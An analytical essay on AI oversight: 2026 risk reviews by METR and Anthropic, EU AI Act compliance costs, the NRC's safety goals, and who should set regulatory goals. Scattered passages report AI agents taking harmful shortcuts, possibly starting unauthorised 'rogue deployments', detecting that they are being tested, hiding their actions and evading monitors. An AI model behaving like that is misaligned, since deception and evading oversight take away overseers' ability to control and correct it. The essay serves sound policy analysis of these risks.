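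Some critics thought even that went too far. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system did what its makers had built it to do. Harmful shortcuts are the logical route, they say, if a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces few norms. They think that saying an agent "willingly" did something moves blame from the company to its product. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of thought, because it is only plausible text. In their view, liability for corporate misbehaviour already gives governments a reason to act that doesn't depend on contested claims about catastrophe.

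They are right that the company is responsible on either interpretation, but their account is less reassuring than they seem to think. If ordinary training produces agents that take harmful shortcuts whenever the permitted options run out, a more capable agent will have more harmful shortcuts available, whether or not it has anything like intentions. Explaining a bridge's collapse by its design does not show that the next bridge is safe. The panel also noted that liability has limits, because it can be hard to prove what caused the damage or what counts as reasonable care, and some losses may be too large for one company to pay.

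### Why the risk was low

Anthropic published a second risk report in August 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it had not noticed.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the company's methods could confidently rule out misalignment, and were unsure whether those methods would detect a higher risk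 if there were one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic claims only that people would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from the belief that the models cannot yet do serious harm unnoticed and are not severely misaligned.

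METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR again judged that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

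METR had also examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. Catastrophic risk could still be low, because starting a small unauthorised operation is much easier than keeping one going while a company tries to shut it down.

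### How long it will stay low

If the risk from AI is low because its capabilities are limited, that assessment holds only while they remain limited. Forecasts of capability are therefore unusually important in choosing the goal of oversight.

The AI Futures Project's "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 gives the shortest prominent forecast. All of its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. Before the update, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The update puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

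These judgments come from a small group that has just changed its mind by a large amount and could do so again. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one laboratory, which is hard to measure even from the inside. When METR studied that kind of speed-up at Anthropic, it found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do, so predicting a catastrophe from it requires further assumptions about how people will train, guard and use AI. Still, METR's reasons for calling the risk low would no longer hold once such systems arrived. A government would need better safeguards in place by then, and making laws usually takes more than a year.

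The *International AI Safety Report* is broader and more cautious. More than a hundred experts, chaired by Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, wrote the 2026 edition, which came out in February. They concluded that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was. They also found that models more often detected that they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour outside it. At a discussion of the report summarised in dig.watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026), Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a main change since 2025. Both the report and the discussion came before the summer's incidents.

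The evidence on misuse is less alarming. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by people using AI had risen markedly since September, as CyberScoop reported in "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks". The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI.

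The finding doesn't settle the matter even for cyberattacks, because many organisations do not follow good practice. A clinic with one part-time technician may have been safe mainly because nobody had time to attack it, and cheap, persistent attacks remove that protection. The finding also covers people who use AI as a tool, mostly cheap open models or illegally resold access to others, so it is little evidence of what the most capable systems might do without instructions.

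### What rules cost

Companies that oppose a rule usually say that it will cost too much, and its supporters usually disagree, but neither side has good measurements for AI. The most detailed estimates are forecasts that the European Commission obtained before it proposed the AI Act in 2021.

The Commission's researchers, led by the think tank CEPS, broke the duties for high-risk systems into tasks, estimated the hours each would take and multiplied them by wages. For their reference case, a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they estimated that a company not already doing any of the required work would pay about €29,000 a year, or 17% of the development cost. In its proposal, the Commission expected a typical supplier to pay €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4%, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checks that the system complied.

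The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, used the 17% figure to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The CEPS researchers replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5% to 15% of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. The first correction alone would reduce the estimate to between about €1.5 billion and €4.7 billion, so a total cited without its assumptions is not very informative.

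The rules also burden small companies more than the average indicates. The same study put the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures for meeting the rules, at €193,000 to €330,000. A company with a hundred products would hardly notice this cost, but a start-up with a single €170,000 system might spend more on procedures than on the product. A government that wants more competition in AI has good reason to worry about such fixed costs, even if the total is modest.

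Nobody has been able to check these forecasts against experience, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027. The nearest measured case is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law drove out about a third of the apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. But the study doesn't measure what users gained in privacy, and its percentages probably don't apply to frontier models, which only a few very rich companies make.

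Recent laws probably place little burden on those companies. CSIS found in 2026 that the AI laws that passed mostly mirror existing industry practice. If a laboratory already publishes a safety framework and tests its models, a law that requires both adds some paperwork and legal risk. It adds little protection while every laboratory behaves well, but under it a company facing pressure from a rival can no longer quietly drop these practices, and a careless newcomer has to adopt them.

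### The cost of waiting

Delay may cost a frontier company more than compliance work does, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to users in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the US and blamed European competition rules. The AI Act caused neither delay, and companies have reasons to blame a regulator for a delay they might have needed anyway. The American early-access framework is voluntary, so its 30 days are not a measured delay either.

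Medical devices offer a better measurement. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Dora Stern compared how long American regulators took to approve the first device of a new type with how long they took to approve later devices of the same type. The first took about seven months longer, or 34%. She estimated the cost of this delay at upwards of 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference. Approval became considerably faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines.

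If AI is similar to the devices Stern studied, much of the delay comes from companies not knowing what the regulator wants, and a clear rule could delay them less than a vague but less strict one. By this reasoning, the lateness of the AI Act's technical standards was itself a burden on companies. However, a device is finished when its maker applies for approval, while developers update AI models constantly, so requiring approval for every update could cause far more delay than Stern found.

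None of these studies estimates what would be lost by slowing frontier development as a whole. That would depend on what the delayed models would have done, which is as uncertain as the danger. OpenAI said its pause in September had hurt it competitively but gave no figure.

### How much evidence should come first

The UN panel described the resulting dilemma in July 2026. As Le Poidevin reported for Reuters, policymakers need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but the evidence cannot keep up with the technology. Two groups of researchers had already given different answers.

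In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that policy should follow scientific understanding and also produce more of it. They note that fields differ in what they accept as evidence, so AI policy needs an agreed standard. To gather more evidence, they would encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. This approach is attractive because rules based on guesses can be costly and target the wrong thing. For example, a legislature that regulated chatbots in 2023 based on the dangers people imagined then might have missed agents altogether.

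Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also value evidence but distrust calls to wait for more of it before regulating. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research to delay regulation. The available evidence is also not neutral, because companies choose what to disclose and researchers find it easier to study harms that have already happened and are easy to count. A high standard of proof will therefore lead regulators to systematically neglect new and diffuse harms. Casper and colleagues argue that regulation should first aim to get the evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so.

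The two papers mostly agree on what governments should do first, since both recommend disclosure and independent research. They disagree more about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Casper and colleagues have the stronger point, because much of the missing evidence belongs to the companies. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, and a supporter of human control might even welcome it, but such redactions mean that the public will often have to accept a reviewer's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

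The amount of evidence required should also depend on the rule. A duty to report serious incidents is a light burden, is easy to repeal, and produces evidence, so a few confirmed incidents seem enough to justify it. A prohibition on superintelligence could deprive people of cures and income for decades, so it needs a much stronger case. Its supporters answer that the decisive evidence might be the catastrophe itself. They have a point, but they then have to rely on arguments about how such systems would behave, and they should expect people to test those arguments harder than a count of accidents.

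The same standard ought to apply to loosening rules. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, legislators relied on expected costs, because no company had yet had to comply. They may well have been right, but anyone who accepts forecast costs as a reason to delay a rule cannot consistently reject every forecast of danger as speculation.

### What would change people's minds

People who think the danger is small should worry if agents are clearly told to stay inside a test environment that outside experts had judged secure, and break out anyway. Carelessness would then no longer explain the escape. The evidence would be even stronger if an agent kept running outside a company for weeks while people tried to stop it, or if a wave of attacks hit organisations that followed good security practice.

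Those who think the danger is large should be reassured if models become much more capable over the next two years while taking fewer unauthorised actions per run, in tests they cannot recognise as tests. It would also help if METR, or another reviewer with full access, could conclude that the risk is low because the safeguards work, even for a model capable of serious damage. If people still do most of the difficult AI research in 2028, the shortest forecasts will have been wrong and governments will have more time.

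The start of the EU's high-risk duties in December 2027 should allow a proper test of what the rules cost. Researchers could record what companies spend on compliance before and after that date, and compare when the same products are released inside and outside the EU. If small companies leave the market, as app makers did after 2018, supporters of the rules will have good reason to narrow them or pay for part of the compliance work. If companies spend about 4% and release their products on time, opponents will need a different argument. Somebody has to collect the figures for 2026 and 2027 before the duties begin, or researchers will have no baseline.

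## Whether one regulator can serve several goals

Most official texts, including Article 1 of the EU's AI Act, list several goals without ranking them. Even with better figures on danger and cost, an official who has to approve or block a model would still need a rule for combining the goals, and the choice of rule can affect the decision more than the figures do.

### One release, two answers

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to release a model that would be worth $40 billion to the people who make and use it. Reviewers agree that the release carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, a little under 1% of the world's annual output.

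An official who weighs costs against benefits multiplies the harm by its probability. The expected loss is $0.1 billion and the gain is $40 billion, so the official approves the release. The official would approve it until the chance of harm reached 4%, where the expected loss equals the gain. A second official applies an acceptable-risk threshold of one in a million and forbids the release because the risk is a hundred times too high, and would forbid it even if the gain were $40 trillion.

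| Chance of the $1 trillion harm | Expected loss | Weighing | One-in-a-million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | Approve | Approve |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Approve | Forbid |
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | Approve | Forbid |
| 1 in 20 | $50 billion | Forbid | Forbid |

One rule allows 40,000 times as much risk as the other. The reviewers could disagree about whether the true chance was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 without changing either decision.

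The first official could count the harm as worse than its price. But even if $1 trillion of damage counted as $10 trillion, weighing would still allow a 0.4% chance of it. The allowed chance would fall to one in a million only if the harm counted as $40 quadrillion, more than three centuries of world output. A one-in-a-million threshold is therefore hard to defend for damage that people can repair, however expensive, but much easier to defend for a permanent loss of control.

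A regulator whose goal is to protect rights would ask for figures that neither official used. Suppose employers screen applicants with the model and it wrongly rejects 100,000 people, who lose $5,000 each. Their total loss is $0.5 billion, five times the expected loss from the catastrophe, but the benefits of the release still easily outweigh the losses. The rights regulator would want to know how the errors are distributed across groups, and whether a rejected applicant could find out about the error and get the decision changed.

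A supporter of fair access would ask who gets the gain and who bears the harm. A small country that gets a thousandth of the gain and would suffer a hundredth of the harm still benefits on average, gaining $40 million against an expected loss of $1 million. But in the bad case it loses $10 billion and may have no one to compensate it. Its government would want to know who would pay for the damage, and whether it could refuse the model or switch it off.

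### Three ways to combine goals

Weighing means converting every goal into one unit, usually money, and choosing the option with the highest total. This method uses all the information and makes trade-offs visible. But it allows a large gain for some people to outweigh a serious wrong to others, as with the job applicants. It is also easy to manipulate, because a company can double the estimated benefit of its own model and nobody can prove the estimate wrong.

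Under a strict ranking of goals, officials satisfy the top goal as far as possible and use the next one only to break ties. If safety is at the top, they should block almost every release, because nearly all of them add some risk. In practice, officials would probably start treating small risks as zero. The ranking would then work as a limit on risk that nobody had written down or debated.

The remaining way is to maximise one goal within limits set by the others. A regulator might allow the most valuable releases, provided that the risk of catastrophe stays below one in a million and that error rates for men and women stay close together. This protects the job applicants from being outweighed by $40 billion. However, a company gains nothing by making a model safer than the limit requires, and a release just over the limit is forbidden while one just under it is allowed. A hundred allowed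 releases, each with a risk just under one in a million, also carry a combined risk of about 1 in 10,000, the same as the single release that the limit ruled out.

Limits seem the best of the three for AI, because people disagree too much about the goals to agree on prices for them. But limits only work if someone can check whether a company has stayed within them.

### Separating promotion from safety

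Legislators can also try to spare officials the choice by giving each agency only one goal. The best-known example is American nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating it. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics said its rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment were too weak. By 1974, according to its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters of nuclear power agreed with the critics that different agencies should do the two jobs. The supporters presumably saw that a regulator suspected of promoting nuclear power could not reassure the public that reactors were safe.

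On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that split the commission (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). The NRC took over safety, and a research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy took over promotion. The Supreme Court wrote in 1983 that Congress wanted to "prevent safety from being compromised by promotional concerns", a passage the NRC's lawyers quote in *Mission Statement Update Options Pursuant to Subsection 501(a) of the ADVANCE Act* (Ezell, Gamin and colleagues, 2024).

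Aviation kept its dual mandate for longer. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces it to a 1958 law under which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both developed civil aviation and regulated its safety. The mandate drew heavy criticism after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in May 1996, and Congress changed it that October in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*.

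Congress removed less of the FAA's duty to promote aviation than people often say. The head of the FAA "shall encourage the development of civil aeronautics" under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Promotion of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce*. Critics also say legislators explained in a note that replacing "promote" with "encourage" was not meant to change how the agency worked.

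Flying on American airlines still became very safe. The FAA's two goals may conflict less than those of most regulators, because passengers avoid an airline whose planes crash. A dual mandate is more dangerous when the people harmed are not the regulated company's customers.

### The nuclear regulator's numbers

Giving the NRC a single goal did not settle how much safety was enough. Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor, and regulators relied on cautious assumptions and several layers of protection. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission and an NRC inquiry both told the agency to explain its objectives better. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (Hossein Nourbakhsh, 2025) describes the safety goals that followed.

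The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed the first set of numbers in 1980. For each kind of risk, it suggested an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower level to aim for. A plant would make further improvements only if they were worth the cost, at a tentative $1 million for each later cancer death avoided and $5 million for each early death avoided.

The final policy of 1986 was simpler. A nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the life or health of people nearby, which the NRC defined as no more than 0.1% of the risk they already face. For people within a mile of the plant, the risk of sudden death in a reactor accident is compared with the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of cancer from the plant is compared with the risk of cancer from all other causes. For example, if 50 in every 100,000 Americans die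 in accidents each year, a neighbour's yearly risk of sudden death from the plant should be at most 1 in 2 million.

The NRC combines goals in roughly the third way described above. Every plant must first provide "adequate protection", a legal minimum. Beyond that, the agency can order an existing plant to make a safety improvement only if the improvement is substantial and justifies its cost. The committee worried in 1986 that cost-benefit analysis would become "a major factor, if not the major factor" in safety decisions, and the legal minimum limits its role.

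Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use its numerical safety goals to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, not to decide whether a particular plant may open. The NRC has never defined adequate protection as a number, and in 1990 it decided that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

The NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, without saying what counted as large. Its staff spent years trying to define the term and found that almost any definition, combined with that frequency, would be far stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent. The NRC ended the effort in June 1993 and relied instead on two measures that engineers could estimate. A core should suffer severe damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation,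 and the containment around it should fail in at most one such accident in ten.

The 1986 goals cover only health, not land or property. An NRC steering group had recommended leaving out any loss of things like farmland and bodies of water beyond their economic value, because it was so hard to quantify. In 2011, the Fukushima accident in Japan forced well over 100,000 people from their homes, but radiation killed few people, if any. Most of that damage would not count under a goal stated in deaths. A limit on AI that counted only deaths would likewise leave out the loss of public trust in courts or elections.

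### How a safety mission changed

A regulator with only a safety goal may ignore the harm caused by refusing approval. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, argued in 2023 that the NRC should consider the harm done when a fossil-fuel plant operates where a reactor could have stood. The committee's 1980 proposal estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes 10 to 200 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large power station generates in a year. The harm from refusals is the strongest argument against separating the goals, and supporters of growth make the same argument about delays to useful AI.

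Congress partly accepted the argument in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. It gave the NRC a year to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would "not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Ezell and colleagues surveyed the mission statements of nuclear regulators abroad and knew of none that mentioned efficiency.

The NRC's lawyers nevertheless concluded that the agency was still not supposed to promote nuclear power. An early draft of the bill had included "improve the general welfare" in the agency's mission, but Congress dropped those words. Hanson (2025), who chaired the NRC at the time, agreed in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083*. He noted that Congress had asked the agency to avoid unnecessary limits, which implies that some limits are necessary. He also thought that staff could not act on a duty to benefit society, because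 the law lets them consider only health and safety when they decide whether protection is adequate. He added that what people regard as beneficial can change within a few years.

The commission chose a different text a week later. Under the new statement, quoted in the NRC's *Mission Alignment* (2025), the agency protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technologies. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300. According to the White House text, the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", as Congress had directed. The order also requires the agency to consider economic and national security when it licenses reactors.

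If Hanson and the lawyers were right, Congress had not directed this. In less than a year, the instruction changed from not limiting nuclear power unnecessarily to enabling it and then to facilitating it, but Congress passed only the first version.

The NRC still describes safety and security as its "North Star" in guidance to staff, but in October 2026 it issued a rule that makes it easier to reuse the Department of Energy's earlier approvals of demonstration reactors when reviewing commercial ones. The department inherited the old Atomic Energy Commission's job of promoting nuclear power, so the rule partly reconnects promotion and regulation, which Congress separated in 1974.

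In November, the NRC narrowed the work of the expert committee that had drafted the first safety goals to new designs and significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to meet the licensing deadlines in Trump's order. The committee's chairman supports the change. It makes sense to concentrate scarce experts on unfamiliar designs, but we can't yet tell whether reactors will be less safe as a result, because serious accidents are so rare that a decline in safety might not show for decades.

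### What unclear goals do to an agency

Two regulators are a small sample, but Chun and Rainey (2005), in *Goal ambiguity and organizational performance in US Federal agencies*, studied 115 agencies. They measured four ways in which an agency's goals can be unclear. People may find it hard to understand the mission, turn it into specific actions, judge whether the agency is succeeding, or know which goals come first. Chun and Rainey then compared these measures with federal employees' answers to a survey in 2000 about management, customer service, productivity and quality of work.

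Agencies whose goals were hard to act on or evaluate did worse on all four measures. Unclear priorities, the closest match to a law with several unranked goals, were linked to worse management but had no reported link to the other three measures. This supports ranking goals less strongly than people might expect.

Later studies mostly confirm that vague goals are associated with poor performance. Jung (2009), in *Goals, Ambiguity, and Performance in U.S. Federal Programs and Agencies*, examined 767 federal programs and found that those with vague targets, deadlines or methods of evaluation got lower ratings from the White House budget office. Programs earned part of their rating for having clear targets, which explains some of that link. But Jung also calculated the share of their goals that 97 agencies had achieved, and found the same pattern.

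*Navigating Ambiguity in Crisis* (2025) analyzed 6,552 responses from South Korean public employees in 2019 and 2020 and found that the harm associated with unclear goals grew when the pandemic arrived. That is a bad sign for AI oversight, where an agency may have to respond to a new kind of attack within days.

None of these studies was an experiment, so poor performance could cause vague goals, or a third factor could cause both. Political attention could be one such factor. *The Political Environment of Public Organizations* (Lee, 2006) found that agencies that attract more political attention tend to have vaguer priorities and criteria for success, and that attention could also make their work harder for other reasons. Jung notes that most studies before Chun and Rainey's had found no support for the theory.

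*A Conceptual Framework for Analysis of Goal Ambiguity in Public Organizations* (Rainey and Jung, 2015) reviews good effects of unclear goals as well as bad ones. One obvious benefit is that legislators who disagree about the goal can still pass a law. Overall, the research gives legislators more reason to write goals that people can act on and check than to limit an agency to one goal.

### Applying this to the EU's AI Office

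Limits are harder to set for AI than for nuclear power. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of its parts, but nobody can yet do this for a frontier model. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in its own models as "low", which officials cannot compare with a numerical limit such as one in a million. A reactor also stays in one place, so the NRC could define its neighbours as the people within a mile or ten miles, but the people a model puts at risk may be anywhere.

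Still, AI regulators could borrow the NRC's solution to the "large release" problem. A regulator that cannot estimate the chance of a catastrophe can set limits on more common events that would have to come first. For AI agents, it might limit the share of runs in which an agent attempts something forbidden, and the share of those attempts that monitoring misses.

If agents misbehave in one run in 10,000 and monitors miss one attempt in ten, misbehavior goes undetected in one run in 100,000. A company that does a million runs a day would then have ten undetected attempts every day. The two failures may also be linked, because agents, unlike a melting reactor core, can try to get around their safeguards. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done.

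The EU's AI Office would be a good place to try this, because it enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It also has something close to a dual mandate, since the European Commission set it up in 2024 with units for safety and compliance as well as units for innovation and robotics research.

If the invented model came before this office, the Commission could use the Act to require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or could restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act contains no number to compare with 1 in 10,000, and the code of practice for these models leaves developers to define what risk they consider acceptable.

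The Commission could separate the office's goals by moving the innovation units elsewhere, as Congress did with nuclear promotion. This would cost little, but it would help only a little if the same commissioner remained responsible for both the units and the office. The Commission would probably do more good by publishing limits for events that testers can count, such as unauthorised access to outside systems, and letting officials consider a model's benefits only once it has met those limits. It could also set limits for error rates in hiring, which would be easier to check than the risk of a catastrophe because hiring errors are much more common.

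The Commission created the office by its own decision, so it could write this order of priorities into that decision without new legislation. But a later Commission could remove it just as easily, and the NRC's experience suggests that even a legislature's wording may not last long.

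## Who has the right to set the goal

Legislatures, presidents, expert agencies, AI companies and citizens consulted directly all have some claim to set the goal of AI oversight. The European Commission and the NRC know a great deal about what they regulate, but that knowledge does not explain why the people who live with the results should accept their choice of goals.

### What makes the expert the boss

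One could argue that the people who understand advanced AI should decide what oversight is for, since passengers don't vote on how to land a plane and advanced AI is at least as hard to understand. The political scientist Robert Dahl examined the general form of this idea in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He called it guardianship, meaning rule by a minority with exceptional knowledge and virtue, and discussed it as a challenge to democracy that goes back to Plato.

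Dahl agreed that people sensibly leave many decisions to experts. But a patient who follows a doctor's advice can stop following it, whereas guardians would keep the final say over everyone. Governing also takes moral judgement, and Dahl saw no reason to think that technical specialists have more of it than other people. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a one-in-ten chance of killing her and will otherwise end her pain, but only the patient can say whether the pain is bad enough to justify the risk.

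In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people may know better than others what a society should aim for. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks nobody may rule others on grounds that reasonable people could reject, and reasonable people disagree about who knows best. A bishop, an economist and an AI researcher would each choose a different panel of experts. Estlund also thinks democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to do better than a random choice, so an electorate that reliably chose badly would lose some of its authority.

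Jason Brennan, also a philosopher, thinks that real electorates are often that bad. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without following the evidence. The defendant would deserve a new trial, and Brennan thinks people have a similar right not to live under incompetent political decisions. Voters know little about policy because one vote almost never changes a result, so they have little reason to learn more. His possible remedies include extra votes for citizens who pass a test of basic knowledge, or a council of such citizens with the power to veto laws. His argument applies well to AI, since few voters could explain what a model's weights are and some mistakes may be permanent.

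One reply is that whoever writes the test could use it to exclude people. Officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and an AI company would have an interest in a test that its critics failed. Estlund adds that even a fair test could select people who share a bias that the test does not detect.

A survey of 51,993 Americans, published by Anthropic (2026) with fieldwork by YouGov in late 2025, gives a hint of what that bias might look like. About 6% of respondents used AI every day both at work and at home. They were disproportionately young, male, urban and college-educated, and they worried less than the general public about every harm the survey listed. Heavy users do not necessarily know more about AI, though. The gap may also matter less than one would expect, because 74% of this group wanted government involved in AI, compared with 71% overall.

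Brennan has since favoured a method that gives nobody extra votes. All citizens vote, take a quiz and report facts such as their age and income, and statisticians then estimate what the public would have chosen if everyone had passed the quiz. This deals with much of the bias, but the losers would have to accept a result based on opinions that nobody actually held. Someone could also score perfectly on a quiz about how models work and still not know whether a faster cure for a disease is worth a small chance of disaster. Brennan's jury analogy has the same limit, because jurors decide what happened but not what counts as a crime.

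### Two judgements in one number

Choosing an acceptable-risk threshold requires a value judgment, even though the threshold is a number. Applying a limit of one in a million involves two questions: how likely is the harm, and how likely should it be allowed to be? Only the first is about facts. NRC engineers could estimate how often a reactor core would melt, but they could not calculate how much a plant should be allowed to add to its neighbours' risk of death. The commissioners set that limit at a 0.1% increase, and they could have chosen 1% or 0.01% without contradicting physics.

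The judgement also depends on who bears the risk. A test pilot may accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for good pay and a job he loves. It would be strange to impose the same chance on his neighbours because the average benefit was high.

Values also affect the risk estimate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose reviewers test a model for three weeks and find nothing dangerous. Whether they call it safe depends partly on whether they fear a false alarm or a missed danger more. They can avoid making that choice for everyone else by reporting the risk as a range, say between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and explaining what would raise or lower it. A legislature could require officials in advance to use the higher figure.

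The wording of a goal affects who sets it, as central banks show. The British government sets the inflation target, currently 2%, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to reach it. The US Congress asked only for "stable prices", so the Federal Reserve itself decided in 2012 that this meant 2%. If a legislature leaves its goal vague, the experts choose part of it. The EU's AI Act leaves them a lot to decide because it calls for "a high level of protection".

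### Expert agencies

The best argument for letting an agency set the goal is that it can keep up with changes in AI. Its staff stay through elections, can read confidential test results, and can revise a benchmark in a month when a new model makes the old one useless. Legislators couldn't do this. The main objection is Estlund's question of why expertise should give anyone the authority to decide for others. The industry may also capture the agency.

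Germany's planned AI security institute shows that an oversight body's goal can be unclear before the body exists. According to LawAI, the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. However, the institute's initial core is to cover both security, through the federal information security office, and safety, through the network regulator. A parliamentary state secretary has since indicated that the institute will grow into something broader, as a group of researchers had proposed in October 2025.

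There are good arguments both for an institute that looks only for hacking ability and for one that also looks for loss of control. The two would hire different people and raise different alarms, and experts cannot choose between them by studying models more closely. If politicians don't choose, whoever writes the first year's work plan will. An agency is a good place to settle the factual part of a threshold, provided that someone with a better claim to make the value judgments has already made them.

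### Companies

AI companies know their models better than anyone and can stop a release within hours, but building a model does not give a company the right to set rules for people who never agreed to them. Companies are free to refuse work. In 2026, the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A right to refuse that work does not by itself include a right to decide how the country fights wars.

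The objection to letting companies set the goal is that they gain from the answer. Anthropic has done more than most companies to address this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes how the share structure in the company's October 2026 filing to go public divides control.

| Who | What they hold | What they control |
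|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share with no claim on profits | Election of a majority of the board |
| Company owned by the seven co-founders | One share with no claim on profits | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
| Holders of ordinary shares | All the shares on sale to the public | At most 49.9% of the vote |

If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's share does not expire, although the arrangement can be amended.

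The trust comes close to what Dahl meant by guardianship. Its members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with a fifth seat empty. They seem well chosen, but Anthropic said when it announced the trust in 2023 that the trustees would elect their successors, so nobody outside the trust can vote them out. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the mission, but in that role they restrain the company's shareholders more than they represent the public.

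Anthropic's mission is hard to enforce. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance profit against a stated public good. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026) thought the company had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance, so the general public cannot.

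The legal form still matters because directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price when someone offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, where the price was so high that ordinary directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, whatever they thought of the buyer. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so that test may come fairly soon.

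### Executives

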